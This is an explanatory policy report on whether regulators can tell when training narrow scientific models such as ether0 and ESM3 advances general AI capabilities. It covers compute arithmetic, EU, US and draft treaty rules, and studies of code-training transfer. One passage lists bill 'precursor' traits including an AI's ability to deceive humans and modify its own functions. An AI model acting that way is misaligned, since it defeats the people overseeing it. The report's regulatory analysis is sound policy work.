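# Can regulators tell when training a narrow scientific AI model advances general capabilities?

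## What a regulator would have to decide

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can write, program, plan and answer questions on almost any subject. A narrow model is built for tasks in a single field, such as predicting protein structures or the weather. Some proposals would halt or slow general-purpose AI and leave narrow scientific models alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that permits AI research in fields such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, so long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning, planning, programming and following instructions, that are useful across many unrelated tasks.

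Suppose a laboratory applies for that exemption. It wants to train a large model that proposes new molecules, works out how to make them from chemicals on sale, and predicts whether they will dissolve in water or reach the brain. It will start from an existing language model, because chemists will ask it questions in English, and it will need several hundred specialised chips for several days. The laboratory is sincere that its aim is chemistry, but the regulator has to decide whether the training would also advance general AI capabilities.

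One such project is ether0, described in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025). The San Francisco organisation FutureHouse built it by retraining Mistral-Small, a general chat model, on 640,730 chemistry problems across 375 tasks. It beat both human experts and the leading general models of the time at designing molecules.

There is a clear case for exempting such work, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and a model that handles only molecules is not that. But a fixed cap on computing would become less effective over time, since by the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. They therefore restrict research into training methods too. This affects chemists, because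 a chemistry laboratory uses the same chips, the same starting models and many of the same algorithms as a company building a chatbot. The rule would stop the chemists' work unless it included an exemption, and the exemption would need a test so that other developers couldn't qualify just by calling their work chemistry.

### How a chemistry model comes about

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction. In pre-training, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict a large body of data. For text, developers hide words and train the model to fill them in, so the hidden words serve as the answers. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute the breadth of general models to this stage, because learning to fill arbitrary gaps leads the model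 to build an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on.

The base model is the model that further training starts from. For ether0, this was Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model already trained for chat.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model imitates worked answers. Narayanan and colleagues got these answers from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and kept 14,021 after shortening them. Many were wrong (R1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in many tasks). This mattered little because the aim was to give their model a habit of reasoning about molecules before the main training began.

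That main training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training step makes answers like the right one more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Narayanan and colleagues trained seven specialist models this way, fine-tuned a single model on the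 specialists' correct answers, and ran reinforcement learning again on all the tasks together. Training for another chemistry model, *Chem-R* (2025), followed a similar sequence of chemical knowledge, imitated reasoning and GRPO, so more than one laboratory has used this approach.

Developers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. This is fairly simple for a narrow model. Developers of a chemistry model, for example, can hold back some of the chemistry problems from training and count how many the model answers correctly. General capabilities have no such obvious test. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators fall back on collections of sample tasks, often multiple-choice questions, and that scores on these are often only weakly related to performance on real work. A regulator who wants to know whether "reasoning" improved will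 have to rely on a sample of reasoning tasks that somebody chose.

Computing is much easier to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual estimate for pre-training is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of chemistry text therefore takes 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Under the draft treaty, a laboratory needs no permission to train a model below 10²² FLOP, needs approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and may not train above that. This model would therefore be just large enough to need approval. For further training of models that predate the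 treaty, the ban starts lower, at 10²³. Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

The formula fits reinforcement learning badly because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, so it is simpler to count chips. The last stage of ether0's training used 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four days. At full speed (989 trillion operations a second each), they would have performed 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Chips rarely get near full speed, especially in reinforcement learning, so the true figure is probably a few times 10²². That much training would still have needed approval under the treaty, and it is not very far below the threshold for the ban.

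This arithmetic doesn't distinguish chemistry from anything else, because a run of 10²² FLOP is the same size whether the model trains on molecules or web pages. A regulator can use compute to choose which projects to look at, but needs some other kind of evidence to decide on the exemption.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Advances general capabilities" could mean any of these:

1. Is the finished model general?
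2. Did this training raise the general abilities of the model it started from?
3. Did the project produce methods or data that would improve the most capable models?

The three questions call for different comparisons. To decide whether the finished model is general, the regulator compares it with some standard of breadth. To decide whether training raised its abilities, the regulator compares it with its base model. The question about methods and data concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, and what their developers could do with the project's by-products; it hardly concerns the chemistry model.

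A regulator would have to decide whether to classify ether0 by its origin or its behaviour. Wang and colleagues would count it as general, since they hold that a general model fine-tuned for one task remains general because it still relies on the internal representation from pre-training. But Narayanan and colleagues report that the intensive chemistry training removed Mistral-Small's general instruction-following and chat abilities, including its capacity to hold a conversation over several turns. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the US bill released by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines forbidden systems to include any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" broad human-level abilities. Under a definition of that kind, the regulator would also have to find out how little retraining restores lost abilities.

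Whether the training raised general abilities depends on transfer, which is a change in performance in one field caused by training in another. For ether0, the reported transfer is negative, at least for chat and following instructions. Reasoning in other subjects could have changed differently, but checking this would require scores in those subjects. Ether0 counts as general under one respectable definition, although no one has reported that its training advanced any general ability.

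The reverse can also happen. Suppose a laboratory takes a one-billion-parameter model that can barely follow a two-step argument and trains it on worked chemistry solutions from a much stronger model. Its score on logic puzzles rises from 20 to 30 percent. The training has plainly raised its general abilities, but the model is still weak and nobody would call it general. The frontier has not moved either, because the stronger model already existed.

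Method spillover is the use in general models of an algorithm, dataset or tool developed for a narrow project. GRPO, for example, came from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning, and developers of general reasoning models then adopted it. The ether0 project produced a method that could spill over in the same way. During training, up to 90 percent of the problems in a batch could be ones where every answer earned the same reward, so the model learned almost nothing from them. Narayanan and colleagues kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it, which reduced this waste without extra computation. The method isn't specific to molecules and would work on any problem with a checkable answer, including the mathematics and programming problems that developers of general models use. A project can therefore produce a method that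 might help build general models, even if its own model has lost its general abilities.

A frontier developer may have gained little, though, because other researchers had already addressed the same waste by discarding the useless problems and sampling new ones. Gains in small models also often fail to carry over to larger ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and research finding that several of the most consequential algorithmic advances give different benefits at small and large scale. A ten-point gain in a small chemistry model is therefore weak evidence of what the same method would do for a frontier model.

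Small projects can also advance general capabilities. Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two large general models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. The draft treaty starts monitoring training at ten times that level. A regulator who looked only at large runs would miss this kind of work, but most small gains are not threats.

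### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever question the law adopts, the regulator must exempt or restrict each application. It can err by exempting work that advances general capabilities or by restricting work that does not.

A wrong restriction first harms the applicant, who loses a project, its funding and perhaps its staff. It also harms people who will never hear about it, such as patients who would have taken a drug that nobody went on to design. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected to the US bill on similar grounds, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. That is an argument against restricting AI in general, and a science exemption that worked would answer part of it. Rules that list broad traits make wrong restrictions more likely. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out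 that the bill would forbid any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' own press release attributes to today's models.

A wrong exemption harms people who had no part in the application, and if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it harms everyone. A single chemistry project is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is more likely that each wrongly exempted method lets general developers get more from the computing they are still allowed, until the thresholds no longer restrain them. Laboratories that obeyed the rule also fall behind those that found a way around it. A wrong exemption is harder to undo than a wrong refusal, because a laboratory can appeal against a refusal but nobody can recall a published method.

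The regulator would have to decide how likely a project must be to advance general capabilities before it refuses an exemption. Let *p* be that probability, *E* the harm from a wrong exemption and *R* the harm from a wrong restriction. Refusing makes sense when *p* × *E* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*E* + *R*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong exemption is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Much of the disagreement over these rules is about the ratio of *E* to *R*. People who take the risk of extinction seriously will set *E* very high, while those who doubt it will see mainly the medicines lost to wrong restrictions.

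The regulator's task is harder if few projects advance general capabilities. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each propose a project, and 20 of the projects would advance general capabilities. A test that catches 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would catch 18, miss 2 and flag 98 harmless projects. If the regulator refused every flagged project, 84 percent of the refusals would be mistakes. (These numbers are invented, but any test for something rare has this problem.) A stricter cut-off would catch the two missed projects but wrongly restrict more harmless ones, while a looser one would restrict fewer harmless projects but miss more of the 20. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, and for decisions made before training, Scher warns that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult.

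A regulator can also limit the harm from its mistakes. The draft treaty allows research in its "controlled" category to continue under monitoring, so a laboratory wrongly placed there loses some time and privacy but keeps its project.

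## How laws and proposals define exempt research

Few legislators or treaty drafters have tried to define when research advances general capabilities. Most have written rules about things that are easier to check, such as a project's purpose, how much computing power it uses or what kind of output the model produces. A chemistry model like ether0 can therefore be exempt under one rule and restricted under another without anyone having measured its general abilities.

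### Research exemptions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI, whatever its purpose, until the developer puts it on the market or into service. (Testing in real-world conditions doesn't qualify.)

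Neither exemption depends on what the model can do. Ether0 has a good claim under Article 2(6) because FutureHouse built it for chemistry research, and that would still be true if the training had also doubled the model's ability to write software. Taken alone, Article 2(8) would cover even a company training the most capable general model in the world, as long as the company had not released it. Another part of the Act, however, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that sells hospitals a model for reading chest X-rays gets no exemption, however narrow the model is.

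This is reasonable for a law about products. If the harm comes from people using an AI system, the regulator can wait until somebody sells it or puts it to use. It would not work for Scher and colleagues, who want to stop certain abilities and methods from being developed at all, because a training method that a chemist sincerely develops for chemistry could also work in a chatbot.

### What "general" means in the AI Act

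Article 3(63) of the Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product by other developers. The Act does not define "significant generality". Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, looked for its meaning in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Recital 97 only repeats the phrase. Recital 98 offers the rule of thumb that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as filling in hidden parts of the data. Recital 99 gives models that handle text, audio, images or video as key examples.

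The rule of thumb is too broad. A model with a billion parameters, trained only on temperature and pressure maps, would meet it even though it could only forecast the weather. In July 2025 the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines with a narrower test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Its examples of models outside the definition include those for playing chess or video games and for modelling the weather or physical systems. The guidelines aren't binding. They call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

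An inspector could check in a few minutes what kind of output a model produces, which is an advantage over trying to measure its reasoning. But ether0 writes out its reasoning in English before it answers with a chemical structure, so this test points towards classing it as general even though it can no longer hold a conversation. Under the guidelines, a model that produces language but performs only a narrow set of tasks, such as generating speech in the form of song lyrics, doesn't count as general. The regulator then has to decide what a narrow set of tasks is. FutureHouse trained ether0 on 375 tasks, which a regulator could treat as a wide range or as the single task of chemistry.

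The guidelines have a separate rule for models that someone else has retrained. The retrainer becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the retraining used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. FutureHouse almost certainly stayed below that threshold with ether0. The last stage of ether0's training used at most 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute used to train the original 24-billion-parameter model if its developer trained it on more than about 2.7 trillion tokens, a modest number for a chat model of that size. The rule depends only on the amount of compute, so retraining that greatly improved the model's reasoning with little compute would also stay below the threshold.

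### A protein model on the boundary

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user supplies whatever is known, perhaps part of the sequence and a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest. It can propose new proteins, predict how a sequence will fold, find a sequence that folds into a given shape and identify the probable function of an unknown protein.

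Qureshi and colleagues make a fair case that ESM3 is a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. Other software can use its predictions for screening or design, so it fits into many downstream systems. Even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which meets the one-billion threshold in Recital 98. It performs several distinct tasks with little retraining, and nothing in Article 3(63) requires the tasks to come from different fields. But every example in Recital 99 is a medium that people use to communicate, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of something much broader than proteins.

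The Commission's guidelines are clearer about ESM3, which generates amino acid sequences. If "language" means human language, the model fails the test however many biological tasks it can do. It also resembles the models of physical systems that the Commission lists as outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

Qureshi and colleagues think this is a mistake, but their concern is biological weapons. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce such dangers only for models with "systemic risk", and only general-purpose models can fall into that category. The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the automatic threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, using criteria in an annex that mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues take that mention as a sign that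 the legislators had biological risks in mind. It is some evidence for their view, though a chatbot that can also read gene sequences would fit the same criterion.

Two of their remedies would have opposite effects on a science exemption. The Commission could count a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. That would bring ESM3 under the Act, but it would also reclassify as general-purpose many of the models a science exemption is meant to protect. Alternatively, legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be classed as a systemic risk without being general-purpose. The Commission could then apply that class to a dangerous protein model and reserve "general-purpose" for models that work across fields. The amendment would take longer, but it is the better fix for anyone who also wants to exempt narrow research.

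Wang and colleagues draw the boundary differently, tracing generality to the representation a model builds in pre-training. They call a model task-specific if its developers trained it for a task they had chosen in advance. Counting a model's tasks or looking at its outputs would not be enough to classify it. ESM3 is hard to classify on this account because it too learned by filling in gaps and can use what it learned for several tasks. But its representation is of proteins, and experiments would have to show whether that helps with anything outside biology.

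The compute figure in the paper needs a correction, which changes the result for the smallest model. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the version with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data. The usual formula gives much less:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach it in 2.4 passes through its data. The small model would have needed about 165 passes. That would put the small model, which anyone can download, about fifteen times below the Commission's compute threshold, and it would fail the compute test as well as the language test. EvolutionaryScale offers the largest version, which exceeds the threshold, only through an online service with safety filters.

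### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft, first published in November 2025, has separate articles on training and research, and only the research article includes the proviso about general capabilities.

Article IV, on training, applies the same compute limits to every field. A new drug-discovery model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the maximum, would therefore be illegal, even though the article on research names drug discovery as work to be encouraged. Under the treaty's definitions, anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intentions.

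The three versions of ESM3 show how this would work for new models of the same sizes. The largest, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be just over the threshold for the ban. The middle one, with 7 billion parameters, would need about 3 × 10²² FLOP for one pass through the data, so it would require approval. The smallest would face no oversight after one pass but would need approval after two. All three do the same kind of work, and the draft gives no reason to think the largest is better at anything except proteins.

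Article IV(4) lets the treaty's technical body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above the ban threshold or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. Because the standard is safety, a laboratory could not win a carve-out just by showing that its model was narrow, and it could in principle win one for a fairly broad model.

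Above 10²² FLOP, a laboratory is also limited to training techniques on an approved list. Inspectors can look up a technique, which is easier than predicting what it will do for general models. For ether0, GRPO might well be on the list, since many developers already use it. FutureHouse's method of keeping a store of useful problems would have been new, so the laboratory would have had to leave it out or wait for the technical body to add it to the list. The list would stop harmless new methods along with dangerous ones.

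Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do. They chose to limit compute instead because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a new AI will be able to do. Article VIII of their proposal, which covers research, still depends on a judgement of that kind. Its first paragraph leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. Its second paragraph permits and encourages such research if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", omitting the words "toward ASI levels".

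The difference matters for small models. In the earlier example, a weak one-billion-parameter model's score on logic puzzles rises from 20 to 30 percent after training on worked chemistry solutions. This project fails the shorter version because it advances the model's general capabilities, but it passes the longer one because it does not move the model towards superintelligence in any useful sense. The longer version should probably govern what is forbidden, because the same paragraph begins by restricting "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. On that reading, the chemistry project is legal but is not work the treaty encourages.

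The draft treaty defines twenty terms and even specifies the speed of the connections between machines in a chip cluster, but it defines neither "general cognitive capabilities" nor "general-purpose AI". The closest thing to a definition is its list of restricted research, which covers improvements in training general-purpose systems that would "significantly" raise their capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing they need. This wording would probably allow FutureHouse's store of problems, because frontier developers had little to gain from those problems.

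The list also restricts decentralised training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This could affect medical researchers, because hospitals sometimes want to train a diagnostic model together without pooling their patients' records. A better way of doing that could also help a developer spread a forbidden training run across many small sites. The method might undermine the treaty even though the diagnostic model would be narrow and the project wouldn't improve any model's reasoning. The proviso about general capabilities doesn't address this case.

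Scher and colleagues leave such questions to a research controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer queries from researchers and change the boundaries as circumstances changed. The Director-General could also make urgent changes, lasting thirty days, without the approval of the United States and China. They compare this with nuclear secrecy, where a US agency makes everyday decisions about which information is restricted. The comparison is helpful, but the treaty starts from the opposite default for applied science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on certain topics, such as the manufacture of atomic weapons, secret until a commission released it. An official can usually tell whether a document is about making a bomb, but the treaty's officials would have to judge an effect that might only appear later, in somebody else's model.

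### An earlier draft without the exemption

The science exemption was not in the earlier draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article IV sets the same compute limits as the later draft, but approval is easier to get. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the laboratory may go ahead, although the authority can extend the deadline. The earlier draft has no list of approved techniques, and carve-outs for medical technology and similar work need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council.

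The rules on research are much stricter. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models if it would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. It doesn't include the qualifiers "significantly" or "dramatically", and it doesn't exempt drug discovery or materials science. FutureHouse's small improvement to GRPO training would be restricted because developers of general reasoning models also use GRPO. The authority would then have to classify the work as banned or controlled.

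This earlier rule is easier to apply, because a regulator only has to determine whether frontier developers use the method and whether the change improves it. But it would also restrict much ordinary science, since narrow and general models share most of their training methods. The later draft avoids some of these mistaken restrictions by relying on a phrase it doesn't define.

### Rules and bills in the United States

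US policy once treated biology as a reason for more scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genes or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A model like the largest ESM3 was over the biological threshold by a factor of ten, while a chatbot trained with the same compute would have been at about a hundredth of the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

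Officials could apply the order without a theory of general capabilities, because they only had to look at the training data. But the order set no percentage for "primarily". A laboratory that trained a model on equal amounts of protein sequences and web text could have argued for the higher threshold, even though that model would have been more general than one trained on proteins alone.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a compute threshold with tests of capability. Its pause on advanced AI applies at 10²⁵ operations, and Stan reports that after the pause companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell such systems. Very few scientific models are that large. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’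 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he spoke with excitement about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' own summary contains no exemption for science, so narrow models would be exempt only if they fell outside the bill's definitions.

The definition of superintelligence does leave out specialist models like ether0. Sanders and Casar first described superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced, as Stan describes it, requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That change affects general models that are about as good as people at many things, but not specialists. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that a separate part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment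 of humanity, however narrow the system is.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits is more likely to cover narrow models. Reason quotes the bill's definition of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Having any one of the six would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the ability to automate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

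A system could have the weapons trait while being very narrow. The chemistry laboratory at the start wants a model that can design molecules and work out how to make them. Those abilities help with finding medicines, but they would also help someone design a poison. Protein models raise the same problem. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack, though they worked from its documentation and call their ratings subjective. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the danger much. If a court decided that even modest uplift was enough, the bill could outlaw a specialised model that has no general abilities and no tendency to lead to superintelligence, though there may be other good reasons to restrict it.

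Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law would not affect most chemistry and protein models, because designing molecules does little to speed up AI research. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term once without defining it.

Other federal proposals rely on training compute or on categories of model. S. 2938, a Senate bill, defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve, so a capability test could later replace the compute threshold. A summary of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from the Office of Rep. Obernolte lists defined terms including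 "foundation model", "frontier model" and "substantial modification", but none for narrow or scientific AI.

### One protein model under each rule

The table shows how these rules would apply to a new protein model the same size as the largest ESM3, trained with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is assumed to be unable to produce human language.

| Rule | What decides the case | Meaning of "general" | Result for the protein model |
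|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 2(6) and 2(8) | Purpose, or stage of development | Not needed | Exempt if solely for research, or until release |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Capability | "Significant generality", undefined | Arguable |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Compute and output type | Mainly the ability to produce language | Outside the definition |
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Compute and approved techniques | Not needed | Illegal without a carve-out |
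| MIRI draft, Article VIII | Effect on general capabilities | Undefined | Research permitted if it meets the proviso |
| Book's draft, Article VIII | Whether it improves frontier methods | Not needed | Restricted if the training method is new and useful to frontier developers |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Compute and type of data | Not needed | Developer must report it |
| Sanders and Casar bill, pause | Compute | Not needed | Unaffected |
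| Sanders and Casar bill, ban | Capability | Better than humans in most domains or tasks | Illegal if it has a precursor trait |
| S. 2938 | Compute | Not needed | Below the threshold |

Most of the rules that give a definite answer do not refer to generality. Where generality decides the case, the drafters have left the main term undefined or, in the Sanders and Casar bill, set a standard too high for any narrow model to meet. The MIRI proviso is the only one of these tests that concerns a change in ability. The others that refer to generality depend on how capable or broad a model is, which a regulator can in principle determine by examining the model alone. To decide whether research "advances" general capabilities, the regulator needs something to compare the result with, and the MIRI draft does not specify whether that is the base model, the best model at the time, or the same model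 trained without the chemistry.

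## What training on code does to abilities outside programming

The most direct way to tell whether training has advanced a model's general capabilities is to compare it with a control run, a training run that differs only in the narrow data or method being examined. Researchers have made many comparisons of roughly this kind with computer code, because developers have long suspected that training on code also improves a language model's abilities outside programming.

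Training on code might teach a model to keep track of values as they change. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3, sets *y* to *x* + 4, changes *x* to 10 and then prints *y*. To predict the output, 7, a model has to work out *y* from the old value of *x* and ignore the later change. In a long program, hundreds of lines can separate the place where a variable gets its value from the place where the program uses it, and the model has to follow the steps in the right order. Predicting prose rarely requires such precise tracking, since the topic and grammar usually narrow down the next word. A model that learned this skill might also get better at following a legal argument or planning a chemical synthesis.

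If so, this complicates a science exemption, because scientists write a lot of code. The chemistry laboratory might train its model on simulation scripts and instructions for laboratory robots only to make it better at chemistry, and also improve its general reasoning.

### Adding code and replacing text

The first evidence came from comparing finished models. Those trained on code often seemed to reason better, but they also differed from the others in size, data and training method, and many developers kept the details secret.

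Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with an existing model of the same size trained on a similar 100 gigabytes of text alone. The model trained with code scored 36.1 percent on analogy questions from China's civil service examination, against 32.2 percent for the text-only model. On questions from the national law examination, the scores were 28.7 and 27.0 percent, and on science questions they were almost equal. On logic questions, they were 40.9 and 36.4 percent, but those percentages fit a test of 22 questions, in which case the difference is one question.

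The model trained with code also had more training data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion, which could explain the gains. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) raise this objection and note that the two models also differed in some details of their design and training settings.

A researcher can introduce code by adding it to a fixed amount of text or by replacing some of the text and keeping the total the same. If an ability improves when code is extra, more training may be the reason. If an ability declines when code takes the place of text, the missing text may be the reason. Petty and colleagues therefore did both, with models of 374 million parameters and a starting point of 132 billion tokens of web text. When they replaced text, code made up between 0 and 90 percent of a constant total. When they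 added code, it made up at most half, and the total grew accordingly:

total tokens = text tokens ÷ (1 − share of code)

When code makes up half of the training data, the model sees twice as much data as it would with the text alone. To separate the effect of code from the effect of more training, the researchers also trained text-only models on the larger totals. They repeated each combination from five random starting points.

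The clearest gain was in translating English sentences into a logical notation. For the hardest sentences, as the share of code went from zero to 100 percent, the trend line rose by 14.7 percentage points when code replaced text and by 16.5 when code was added. The second figure extends the trend beyond the data, because added code never exceeded half of the total. Within the range tested, the rise was about 8 points. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had learned from code to close their brackets, and found the brackets no better balanced than before. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved. When code replaced text, arithmetic performance peaked at a code share of 40 to 50 percent and then declined.

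Other abilities got worse with more code. Scores fell on rewriting active sentences as passive ones, recognising what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. They fell even when the models trained on the same amount of text, so a lack of text can't fully explain the drop.

Petty and colleagues also looked at the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. Training on more code made the effects vary more across tasks and raised results at the upper end. The paper's discussion describes a significant overall improvement, but the average change was not statistically significant in the test it reports in detail. A regulator who defined general capabilities as an average over many tasks would have found no clear advance, even though looking only at arithmetic would have shown one.

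Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) replaced text with code in the training data of models with up to about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Petty and colleagues' summary, more code reduced the models' world knowledge, and performance on language tasks declined once code exceeded a quarter of the data.

The two designs also correspond to different readings of a law against advancing general capabilities. The adding design comes closest to testing whether a project improved its model. The replacing design tests whether code improves general abilities more than the same amount of ordinary text. A laboratory's code could easily improve its model, but less than web pages would have. The laboratory would then violate the law under the first reading but not under the second.

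### Which properties of code matter

If nothing but real programs had these effects, an inspector could search the training data for such programs. Experiments that damage code in selected ways test whether that search would be enough.

In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage…*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single programming language or a single source of text. They gave the models logic problems with three possible answers: proved, disproved or unknown. A 124-million-parameter model trained on Python scored 34 percent, one trained on Wikipedia scored 14 percent, and one trained on general web text scored zero. The pattern was similar in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

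That difference is weak evidence of better logic, because guessing among three answers would score about 33 percent. The web-text model seems to have scored zero because of the form of its answers. In the two samples printed by Uchiyama and colleagues, it gave a permitted answer once and an invented one once, and both times went on to repeat phrases from the question. The Python model had learned to answer in the right format. When Uchiyama and colleagues trained the models on the logic problems, web text had the advantage over code. A regulator who compared only the first scores would have recorded a large improvement in reasoning that probably did not occur.

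Uchiyama and colleagues also shuffled the variable names in the Python code, so that the programs were still grammatical but no longer made sense. The score fell to zero, which they take as evidence that a model learns from the dependencies between variables. But the score also fell to zero when they replaced the names with random strings, which removed the English words from the code. The models may just have lost the vocabulary they needed to read the questions.

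Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, report a much larger set of 3,331 experiments on pretrained language models. They took models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them supervised fine-tuning on 120,000 instructions with answers. The answers were ordinary English, programs in ten languages, or a mixture. They also tested altered programs with no spaces, meaningless variable names, comments about astrology or cooking, or a made-up syntax. Other versions rewrote the programs as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

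Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each model, one without fine-tuning and three fine-tuned on English, code or a mixture of the two. A version with code in its fine-tuning data did best on 64 percent of language and general-knowledge tasks and 86 percent of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. Because two of the four versions included code, one of them would do best about half the time even if the choice of version made no difference. The advantage from code was therefore modest on language and general-knowledge tasks and substantial on mathematics and code understanding.

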